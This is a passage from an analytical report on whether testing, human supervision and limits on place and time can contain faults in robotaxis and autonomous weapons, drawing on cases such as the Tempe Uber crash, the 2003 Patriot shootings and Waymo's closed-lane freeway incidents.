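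An enemy can make a rare failure common. Suppose a certain pattern of tape on a roof makes a weapon mistake a bus for a missile launcher, and the pattern occurs by chance on one bus in a million. Testers would almost never see it. An enemy who discovered it could put it on every bus in a city to make the army waste its weapons or kill civilians. Researchers have similarly used a strip of tape to make a self-driving Tesla read a 35-mile-an-hour sign as 85 and speed up.

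The 3/*n* rule depends on triggers turning up about as often in use as in tests, and an enemy tries to make them turn up more often. Testers can hire a team to play the enemy, and Directive 3000.09 requires tests against an enemy who adapts, but these tests cover only the tricks the team has thought of. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen noted that engineers would need new methods to test weapons that learn or adapt, since such weapons can change after the test.

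Secrecy makes all these problems harder for outsiders to judge. An army has good reasons to hide its weapon's weaknesses, because an enemy could exploit them. But secrecy also hides poor testing from parliaments, allies and the public. When an army says only that a weapon passed, nobody outside can tell whether it had 30 trials or 3,000, or whether testers tried to fool it. Robotaxi companies keep secrets too, but police and passers-by see their crashes.

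### Evidence that would settle the question

For a road fleet, an independent body would have to set the rules for counting crashes before it saw the results. Companies would report miles and crashes by software version, type of road and weather. Academic specialists quoted by Infobae say the lack of uniform standards now makes it hard to compare companies' figures.

With such data, regulators could conclude that a fleet had a lower death rate than American drivers had in 2025 if it drove 570 million miles with no more than two deaths. A fair comparison would also need a human death rate for the same kinds of road. Each new software version could then go through a fixed set of hard scenarios and a limited release. In that release, about 800,000 miles without an injury crash would show that the version was no worse than Waymo's human benchmark, and a tenth of Waymo's fleet could drive that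 far in about two weeks. A version as good as the present software would have an injury crash in about four out of ten such trials, so regulators should let a company extend the trial after one crash. Mileage can't rule out a fault that disables every car at once, so regulators would also need evidence about the design, such as proof that the emergency brakes work when the main software fails.

For a weapon, the army would first have to say how many wrong attacks it would accept, in what surroundings and against which types of target. Independent testers with access to secret material would run enough trials to check that number, including some that the developers had never seen. A separate team that knew how the software worked would try to fool it. After the weapon entered service, investigators outside the unit that used it would compare its logs with what it had hit. The army would repeat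 the trials after each significant update and whenever the enemy changed tactics.

A navy could come close to this standard for a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea, because few other objects there move like missiles and testers can replay thousands of recorded flights. Nobody can list everything that a drone searching a city for its own targets might mistake for a target, and the drone's users would learn about many of those mistakes only after an attack.

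## Do human supervisors catch faults in time?

Because testing misses some rare faults, companies and armed forces often rely on a person to catch the rest. That person has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, and then the command has to reach the machine. Even a careful supervisor can't prevent the harm if these steps take longer than the fault takes to cause it.

### Five steps and the time they take

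The times in this table are rough illustrations, in seconds.

| Step | Driver watching the road | Remote worker answering an alert | Air-defence crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Understand | 0.5 | 5 | 25 |
| Decide | 0.3 | 2 | 10 |
| Act | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Command arrives | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Total | 1.5 | 12.25 | 43 |

A car at 45 miles an hour covers about 20 metres a second. The driver in the table would start braking after 30 metres, while the remote worker's command would arrive after nearly 250. A remote worker therefore can't save someone who steps into the road, but can help a car that has already stopped.

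Air-defence crews have more time than drivers but also more to work out. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to four minutes and six to seven minutes for two types of Iraqi missile. The crew can use only part of that time, because the radar must first detect the missile and the interceptor takes time to reach it. One Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The crew in the table would need 43 seconds of that, and a single unanswered radio call could use up the remaining 17 or so.

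### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if it made a mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

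| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
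| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Directly in the car's path; held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it did not use her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also not prepared it for people who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

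Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. It relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. By the time the alert sounded, the car was less than four metres from the pedestrian.

The operator looked down about six seconds before impact, just before the software first detected the woman. She looked up with about one second left and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to react in time to prevent the crash.

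Investigators called the Uber operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which means paying too little attention to a machine because it usually works. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. But she streamed a show for the whole trip, which is much more than a lapse of attention, so the crash is weak evidence of how a conscientious operator would perform and stronger evidence against relying on one person whom nobody checks. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one about five months earlier, and its supervisors rarely looked at video from inside the cars. In roughly the ten months before the crash, Uber caught 18 other operators breaking its phone rules.

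A second automatic system would probably have been a better back-up than the operator. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. The car's emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

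### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot crews that shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq were at their posts and watching their screens, so those shootings are better evidence about attentive supervisors.

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for defending against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He argues that the mode was a poor fit for lower airspace, where friendly aircraft are common and objects are harder to identify.

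In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic query asking the aircraft to identify itself, got no reply and fired, killing the two airmen aboard.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes several faults that together caused the shooting. The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile was so broad that it fitted a descending jet. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without warning the aircrew. The battery had not loaded one of the identification codes, and some of its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the battery's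 crew had an incomplete picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that people could check again before the system could fire. On 2 April the system falsely reported a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order had the same effect as an order to fire. The interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 with its own seeker and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

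Hawley blames radar interference for the false missile track. According to a US Central Command summary, cited in a news report in the AI Incident Database, two batteries mistook the jet itself for a missile. In either case, people could have prevented the engagement but misunderstood the situation. The crew could also have aborted the interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because nobody did. Hawley thinks the board was judging with hindsight.

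American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, two of which hit friendly aircraft. The software could have produced that 18% error rate while classifying almost every aircraft correctly. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile, it would raise about two false alarms alongside nine real ones. A crew that trusted every alarm would usually be right, and so would have little experience of false ones.

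Crews could have learned about the problem before the war. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, found that operational tests had revealed the misclassifications, but that operators' training had not included this information. According to an Army briefing cited in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft.

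After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of action. No more missiles came, so the effect of the delay was never tested.

People also misidentify targets when no Patriot computer has given them wrong information. In the same war, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy system and fired on it. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg misidentified a US Navy jet over the Red Sea and shot it down, which officials called preventable, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

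### Staying alert for hours

The general who asked Hawley to study the 2003 shootings described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, studied this kind of watching in the 1940s to find out why radar operators missed submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer that moved one step round a blank dial every second, and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened 12 times every half-hour. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three. Faults in a reliable machine can be much rarer than these jumps, and its supervisor may wait months for one.

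In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer and manage fuel in a flight simulation while a program monitored the engines. Participants also had to catch any engine faults the program missed. They caught about 33% of these faults when the program's reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it kept changing, probably because they had learned not to trust it. In a further test, participants with no other tasks caught nearly all the faults.

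The NTSB's summary of such research concludes that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and worse when failures are rare. Improving the software can therefore make a vehicle safer by less than engineers expect. Suppose a car's software makes 100 dangerous mistakes per million miles and its supervisor catches 80% of them, which leaves 20. If engineers cut the mistakes to ten but the supervisor then catches only 30%, seven remain, so the car is about three times as safe rather than ten times.

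### Taking back the wheel

In 2019 Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automated systems. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and after practice, and slower if they had been holding a device or looking away from the road.

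Some drivers are much slower than average to take control from an automated car. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 miles an hour and asked them to take over when there was no immediate danger. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with no other task and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. The slowest response took nearly 26 seconds, during which a real car would have travelled about 800 metres.

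A driver who responds quickly can still respond badly, by taking the wheel before understanding the traffic. When Christian Gold and colleagues warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle, those with less time acted sooner but checked their mirrors less and braked more.

These experiments probably overstate how well drivers would respond on an ordinary commute, because volunteers know that a researcher is watching and usually expect something to happen within the hour. But nobody in a simulator risks injury, so some of the slow responses may reflect a lack of urgency.

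### How many machines one person can handle

Robotics researchers use the term "neglect tolerance" for how long a robot keeps performing acceptably when nobody is attending to it. In the early 2000s Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and Jacob Crandall, then at Brigham Young University, helped develop a simple estimate of how many robots one person can manage:

*number of robots = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

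Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working properly again. For example, if a delivery robot runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can manage ten robots, because the other nine keep running while the person helps one.

The formula gives an upper limit, because it assumes that no two robots need help at once and that the person can switch between them instantly. If the person needs an extra 30 seconds to understand each robot's situation, the interaction time rises to 1.5 minutes and the number of robots falls to seven. Requests can also overlap. If they come at random and some take much longer than others, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of about two minutes with ten robots and about half a minute with five. A two-minute wait is usually acceptable for a robot on a pavement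 but may be too long for a drone low on battery.

The estimate also holds only if the supervisor knows when a robot needs help. A robot with an undetected fault doesn't request help, so its supervisor has to look for mistakes. The faulty gun in the earlier example fires at a civilian car every 30 seconds. If checking each target takes ten seconds, one person could supervise at most three guns, and only without ever looking away.

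### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies employ remote staff to respond when a car signals that it cannot determine how to proceed. These workers do not watch each car continuously, so a robotaxi with remote assistance still counts as unsupervised.

Waymo (2026) reports that about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time in February for its fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one worker for every 43 cars, although some would have been parked or charging. By the formula, a worker who spent 30 seconds on each request could handle 43 cars only if each ran for at least 21 minutes between requests. Human Progress, a website about long-term trends, reports that Chinese regulators used to require roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule.

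Outsiders cannot check whether Waymo's staffing is adequate. In 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. A low ratio of staff to cars could mean that the cars rarely need help or that they often wait for it.

Most of these workers can only give advice. Waymo's workers answer questions and suggest what to do, and only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla told Markey that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, does not allow remote driving. Interiano (2026) says in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if no worker answers, the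 lorry makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

Markey's office also raises concerns about delays in the connection. Waymo's signals take about 150 milliseconds each way to reach its American staff and 250 to reach those in the Philippines, who make up half its remote workforce. At 45 miles an hour, a car travels about 10 metres during the half-second round trip to the Philippines. That delay would matter a great deal for remote driving, but it matters much less when a stopped car is waiting for advice, because the worker takes several seconds to read and answer the question anyway.

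After the collision with a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, a remote worker in Michigan called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The worker could not have prevented the collision.

### The wrong answer in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a remote worker overruling a car that had stopped correctly. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus in Austin was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires, and sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. It did not hit anyone.

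The car's software had chosen the safe action, but the human worker checking it gave a wrong answer that reversed the choice. The worker was in the United States, so the distance to the Philippines can't explain the mistake. Investigators have not said what the worker could see or why they answered wrongly. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 at the earliest.

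Companies told Markey that their cars would reject dangerous advice. This car did not, which is evidence against relying on that safeguard, though one case can't show how often it fails. A car that needs help because it can't detect whether a bus is loading children may also be unable to recognize a wrong answer.

Five human drivers also passed the bus, four before the Waymo car moved off and one after it. Someone who favors judging cars by their overall record could fairly point out that an ordinary driver might have ignored the bus without asking anyone.

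A worker who catches most of the software's mistakes can still make the system worse. Suppose cars stop 10,000 times and wait for a worker's permission to continue, and 20 of the stops are unnecessary. If the worker lets the car continue in 80% of those cases, 16 cars no longer block traffic. But if the worker also wrongly lets the car continue in 0.5% of the 9,980 correct stops, about 50 cars drive into possible danger. The company could avoid many of these errors by requiring a second worker to agree before any car passes a school bus.

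### Conditions that make supervision easier

Defenders of human supervision reply that these failures come from badly designed jobs, and that people do well when they get early alerts, have few other tasks and can stop the machine safely. The experiments support part of this argument, because participants with a single task caught nearly all the faults. An operator in a quiet warehouse who gets 30 seconds' warning and has a reliable stop button has a much easier job than a Patriot crew.

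Early alerts help only if most of them are worth answering. In Tempe, the software could have sounded an alert as soon as it began changing its classification of the woman, more than five seconds before impact. But such software may have the same trouble with roadside objects many times a day. If it raised a false alarm every ten miles and a real emergency occurred every 10,000 miles, the operator would hear 1,000 false alarms for each real one and might ignore them all.

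Being able to stop the machine easily also helps less in air defence. A robotaxi moving slowly through a car park can stop whenever its supervisor is unsure, which causes a short delay, but a Patriot crew that holds fire when unsure may let a missile hit a barracks. Even Hawley accepts that defence against many ballistic missiles at once requires a high level of automation.

Training can help supervisors recognise the machine's mistakes, but it takes time. After 2003 the Army started teaching crews that Patriot could be wrong and how to question its classifications. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar errors still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script, and that crews changed jobs before they became truly proficient. Another approach is to plant fake faults so that supervisors see them regularly. Airports do something similar by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures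 that security staff check.

### Evidence that would show whether supervisors help

Robotaxi companies could start by publishing how often their cars ask remote staff for help, how long the cars wait for an answer and how often the answer is wrong. They should also report how often cars reject bad advice, since they present that as the safeguard against human mistakes. Regulators could then see whether errors become more common when each worker handles more cars or late in a shift, which lasts 12 hours for Aurora's remote staff.

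To test whether supervisors catch rare faults, researchers would need to plant them during ordinary shifts, without telling the supervisors when to expect them, and count how many the supervisors caught before harm would have occurred. If supervisors caught all of 300 planted faults, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence, by the 3/*n* rule, that supervisors miss fewer than 1% of such faults. The researchers would also have to count the correct actions that supervisors stopped or changed, and compare the results with those of the machine working alone.

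Testing air defence crews would require exercises lasting days, with thousands of simulated friendly flights and only a few missiles. Some friendly aircraft would have broken identification equipment, and the software would sometimes report missiles that did not exist. If trained crews caught nearly all these errors without letting real missiles through, armed forces would have good reason to rely on them. Otherwise, safety would have to depend on limits or automatic safeguards that work even when the crew is wrong.

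## Do limits on place and time contain faults in practice?

Limits can work even when no supervisor notices a fault, because a car that stays off freeways can't hit a road crew on one. But the machine has to obey the limit, and someone eventually has to decide whether to lift it. Waymo's freeway service is the fullest recent test of both. Between April and November 2026, the company and its regulators restricted the service several times because its cars kept driving into closed lanes.

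### Closed lanes in Phoenix and the Bay Area

Waymo opened driverless freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix on 12 November 2025. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo engineering director, said crashes are more severe at freeway speeds and that construction and police activity can differ there.

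According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote and the regulator published, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into a freeway construction zone on 11 April. Five more such entries followed on 19 April. Road authorities had planned these closures in advance, so Waymo could in principle have kept its cars away from them. A company safety committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them.

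On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. Elliot Slade, who rode through a construction zone in a Waymo car that month, said it sped up despite signs, lights and police ahead, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and Waymo stopped offering freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami.

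Waymo decided on 8 June to recall the software in all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a person. It gave two causes. Sometimes the software failed to recognise a construction zone, which is a fault in the interpreting stage. It could also give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, which is a fault in planning. For example, a car might steer through a gap in the cones to avoid a lorry drifting towards it.

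Waymo installed new software between 16 and 29 June. The update was meant to help its cars recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards and slow down if they might already be inside one. Driverless cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. Public rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Waymo said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that its cars would again use freeways throughout its service area, "including areas with construction".

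### The same fault in the autumn

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes at least eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to a later recall filing cited in Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026). On 6 November the company changed its operations so that its cars would meet fewer closures. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that road workers had closed with cones, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

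California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gives a different date for what may be the same incident. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that, according to a DMV spokesman, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on 5 November. If this was the same incident and the DMV's date is right, the cars entered before Waymo made its change, so the incident can't be used to judge whether the change worked.

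On 6 November, Highway Patrol officers on Interstate 280 in San Francisco were using their cars to slow traffic so that someone could clear debris from the road. A driverless Waymo tried to get past them, and several officers had to block it with their cars before it stayed back. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* adds that the Highway Patrol had not communicated with Waymo about the incident.

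On 11 November the DMV indefinitely barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the latest incidents followed earlier restrictions and repairs, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets the same day, though it kept testing there with trained staff behind the wheel.

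Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November. It covers all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company said nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane incidents and that it was still working on a repair (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

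### California's rules of April 2026

The DMV adopted rules on 28 April that let it place targeted restrictions on a driverless fleet, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). It could therefore ban Waymo from freeways and leave the rest of the company's service running. In October 2023, after a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian, the DMV suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits.

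A targeted restriction has a safety advantage over a full suspension, as well as a commercial one. By Waymo's own figures for city streets, a full suspension that sent passengers back to human drivers would cause about three extra injury crashes for every million miles those drivers took over. A regulator who can restrict only the dangerous part of a service doesn't have to accept those extra crashes, and may be willing to act sooner.

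Under the same rules, local officials can respond to an emergency by declaring a temporary zone that driverless cars must stay out of or leave, according to Sierra Daily News. Companies have two minutes to get their fleets to comply, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. That is fast enough for a street that firefighters will occupy for hours, but a car at 65 miles an hour covers more than two miles in two minutes. An electronic zone would therefore often come too late to protect someone clearing debris from a freeway, so the car itself has to recognise that the police are holding back traffic.

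### Limits that depend on the faulty software

Keeping driverless cars off freeways removed the hazard quickly. Waymo imposed its May restriction the day after seven cars drove between cones into freeway closures, and its filing lists no further entries before freeway driving resumed on 25 June. Measures that left the cars on freeways but tried to keep them away from closures worked less well. Waymo had promised better awareness of closures after the April incidents, but the seven May entries still happened. If Infobae's date is right, the change of 6 November failed within three days.

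A limit gives little protection if the machine needs its faulty software to tell where the limit is. A car can stay off freeways by following a map, because freeways don't move. To stay out of closed lanes, it needs either an up-to-date list of every closure or software that reliably recognises cones and signs. The software's faults included poor recognition of construction zones.

The full restriction worked only while it was in force, and Waymo lifted it because it believed it had repaired the fault. The repair failed, but it is hard to tell how badly. Waymo reported 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. But the fleet had grown, and the cars may have passed many more closures in the autumn. Without a count of those closures, outsiders can't work out whether the new software was better than the old.

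A repair can make a fault much less frequent and still leave a serious problem. Suppose a fleet passes 100 closed lanes a night, and a repair cuts the chance of entering each one from 1% to 0.1%. Entries would fall from an average of one a night to one every ten nights. If engineers first tested the repaired software on 300 closures, they would have a 74% chance of seeing no entries. By the 3/*n* rule, that result would show only that the chance of entering was below 1%, the rate before the repair.

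In the summer Waymo itself decided when the evidence was good enough, but in California the DMV now has to agree. According to CBS News, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. This is a better arrangement because the restriction loses Waymo money, which gives the company a reason to be optimistic about its own repair. But the DMV has not said publicly what failure rate would be low enough. It could, for example, require the cars to encounter 3,000 closures without entering any, which by the same rule would put the chance of entering one below 0.1%.

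Another limit, automatically closing a stretch of freeway to the rest of the fleet after the first entry, could have reduced the number of entries without any repair. The 13 entries in the spring happened on only three days, probably because many identical cars met the same few closures, so this limit might have kept out most of the later cars. It works only if someone, such as a remote worker or a police officer, quickly recognises the first entry as a mistake, and if the cars arrive far enough apart.

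### When the limit itself fails

Conditions can change inside the area where a machine is allowed to operate. For example, a dry road can flood within ten minutes of a car setting off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns Waymo cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. While it worked on a repair, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated the cars' maps, and every affected car had these changes by 20 April 2026. Some of its cars in Atlanta still met floodwater in May, and one needed recovery, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*.

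A machine can also miscalculate its position. In August 2025 a drone crashed in a field in south-eastern Estonia. Estonian officials thought it was probably a Ukrainian drone on its way to a target in Russia, and that Russian jamming of satellite navigation had sent it off course. A geofence may not help in such a case, because the software won't turn the drone back if it calculates that the drone is inside the permitted area.

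Navigation errors can grow with distance. A drone that has lost satellite navigation may estimate its position from its speed and heading. If the heading is wrong by two degrees, the drone will be about 3.5 kilometres off course after 100 kilometres and 21 kilometres off after 600. A boundary that leaves a safe margin around a town on a short flight may therefore leave none on a long one. Cameras that recognise landmarks can correct the error, though they work less well at night, in cloud and over water.

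The software that enforces a limit can also have a bug. On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing a Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in southern Maryland when its operators lost the radio link. The helicopter was programmed to return to base if this happened, but it flew about 23 miles north-north-west and entered the restricted airspace around Washington, coming within about 40 miles of the capital. After about half an hour, the operators restored the link from another ground station and brought it back. The Navy blamed a software problem for the helicopter's failure to return and grounded its other Fire Scouts while it investigated.

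The Fire Scout averaged about 46 miles an hour while out of contact, so if it had turned towards Washington it could have arrived in less than an hour. Nobody was hurt, and a single test flight can't show how often such faults occur. But the case is a warning about limits that take effect only when the link fails, because ordinary flights never test them. Testers have to cut the link deliberately, many times and in different phases of flight, to find out whether the return-to-base software works.

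A separate device can guard against faults in the main software. For example, a small unit with its own battery and satellite receiver could cut a drone's engine once it crossed a boundary. Engineers could test such a simple unit much more thoroughly than a whole autopilot. But if jamming gave both receivers the same false position, the unit would fail along with the autopilot. A timer would still work, because it doesn't depend on the drone's position. Cutting the engine is dangerous if people are underneath, so the boundary has to leave enough room for the drone to fall.

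Obeying a limit can also cause trouble. In April 2024 a driverless Waymo in San Francisco came to a closed road near a freeway ramp. The only other route led onto the freeway, where Waymo then allowed its cars only with a human driver. The car pulled over in an area blocked off by cones, and other cars followed it into the closure. Six Waymos got stuck, and clearing them took up to 30 minutes, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024). The limit probably still made the public safer, since a short traffic jam is less dangerous than a driverless car on a road the company wasn't ready for.

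### Why a commander's knowledge goes out of date

A robotaxi can return to its depot and receive a new map every day. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon relies on what they know about the area at launch, and that knowledge becomes less reliable the longer the weapon searches. This is one reason the UN's negotiating text mentions limits on duration and area.

Suppose a commander checks an area, finds no civilians and activates a weapon. Civilians then arrive at random, at an average rate of *λ* per hour. The chance that nobody arrives within *T* hours is e^(−*λT*), so:

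*chance that at least one civilian enters = 1 − e^(−λT)*

The table gives this chance for three places.

| Time since the check | Remote valley (one arrival every 50 hours) | Farm track (one every 2 hours) | Country road (20 an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.2% | 4% | 81% |
| 30 minutes | 1% | 22% | More than 99.9% |
| 2 hours | 4% | 63% | Practically certain |
| 6 hours | 11% | 95% | Practically certain |
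| 24 hours | 38% | More than 99.9% | Practically certain |

A commander can also use the formula in reverse to calculate how long the weapon may search. If they accept a 5% chance that a civilian has entered, the limit is about two and a half hours in the valley, six minutes on the farm track and nine seconds on the country road. So armed forces could agree on one acceptable chance and use it to calculate the time limit for each mission, even if no single time limit suits every place.

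The size of the area also matters. If people are equally likely to cross any part of its edge, doubling the radius doubles the length of the edge and so doubles *λ*. For the farm track, the chance that someone enters within half an hour then rises from 22% to 39%.

These figures assume that the commander's first check did not miss anyone already there, such as a civilian asleep in a barn. They also assume that *λ* stays constant and that people arrive independently. Both of these assumptions often fail in war. Families flee together after an explosion, and a road that is empty at night may be busy in the morning. Suppose a weapon starts searching at 4 a.m., when one person arrives every ten hours on average. The chance that anyone enters by 6 a.m. is 18%. If the rate then rises to five an hour, the chance by 7 a.m. is more than 99%. A commander who used the night-time rate for all three hours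 would put that chance at only 26%.

The formula also doesn't give the chance that the weapon kills someone, because a civilian who enters the area may leave before any attack or stay far from the target. To estimate the harm, the commander would have to multiply the chance of entry by the chance that the weapon strikes while the person is close enough to be hurt.

*T* is the time since someone last checked, not necessarily the time since launch. If an operator looks at fresh pictures of the farm track every ten minutes and stops the weapon when anyone appears, the chance that somebody has arrived since the last check never exceeds 8%, however long the weapon searches. Regular checks could therefore make a long search about as safe as a short one, but only if the radio link works. If jamming cuts the link, *T* keeps growing, and a weapon built to respect a ten-minute limit would have to stop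 attacking until it got new information.

### Records that would show whether limits reduce harm

Crash reports miss most of what happened in the Waymo case. The federal form has a field for whether the car was within its operational design domain. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a report that Waymo filed in May 2026 about a freeway crash, with that field marked yes. But a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anything doesn't trigger a crash report, even if workers had to jump out of its way.

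To judge a limit on freeway driving, regulators would need to know how many closed lanes the cars encountered, how many they entered and which software version each car was running. Entering 11 of 1,100 closed lanes would be an error rate of one in 100, while entering 11 of 110,000 would be one in 10,000. Companies should also record when they imposed, changed and lifted each limit, and what evidence they had for lifting it.

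The records should include the harm that a limit causes elsewhere. If a robotaxi can't use a freeway, it may take a longer route through streets with pedestrians and cyclists. Regulators could take trips between the same places and compare crashes per trip before and after a freeway ban, because crashes per mile could hide the effect of the extra distance.

Companies could learn more by lifting a limit in one city at a time and waiting long enough between cities. In October and early November, Waymo's fleet had an entry about every 4.6 days across five freeway markets. If entries were spread equally across the markets, each city would have one about every 23 days. The chance of seeing no entry in a city in two weeks would be 55%, and it would take about ten weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Since entries come in clusters, the wait might have to be longer. In July a Waymo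 spokesperson expected San Francisco and Los Angeles to follow Phoenix within days, according to Gizmodo. A gap of days was too short to learn much from Phoenix, although driverless cars had by then been back on freeways for about a month.

Engineers can also measure what a limit prevents. Waymo's freeway tests with staff behind the wheel could show how often the software tries to enter a closed lane before the driver takes over. An army could let a weapon's sensors and software keep running after its time limit, with the warhead locked, and record what it would have attacked. If the share of wrong targets rose from 1% in the first ten minutes to 10% after two hours, that would be direct evidence for a short limit. If the share stayed the same, the army could reasonably argue for a longer limit in similar surroundings.

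## Can faulty machines be stopped safely and repaired?

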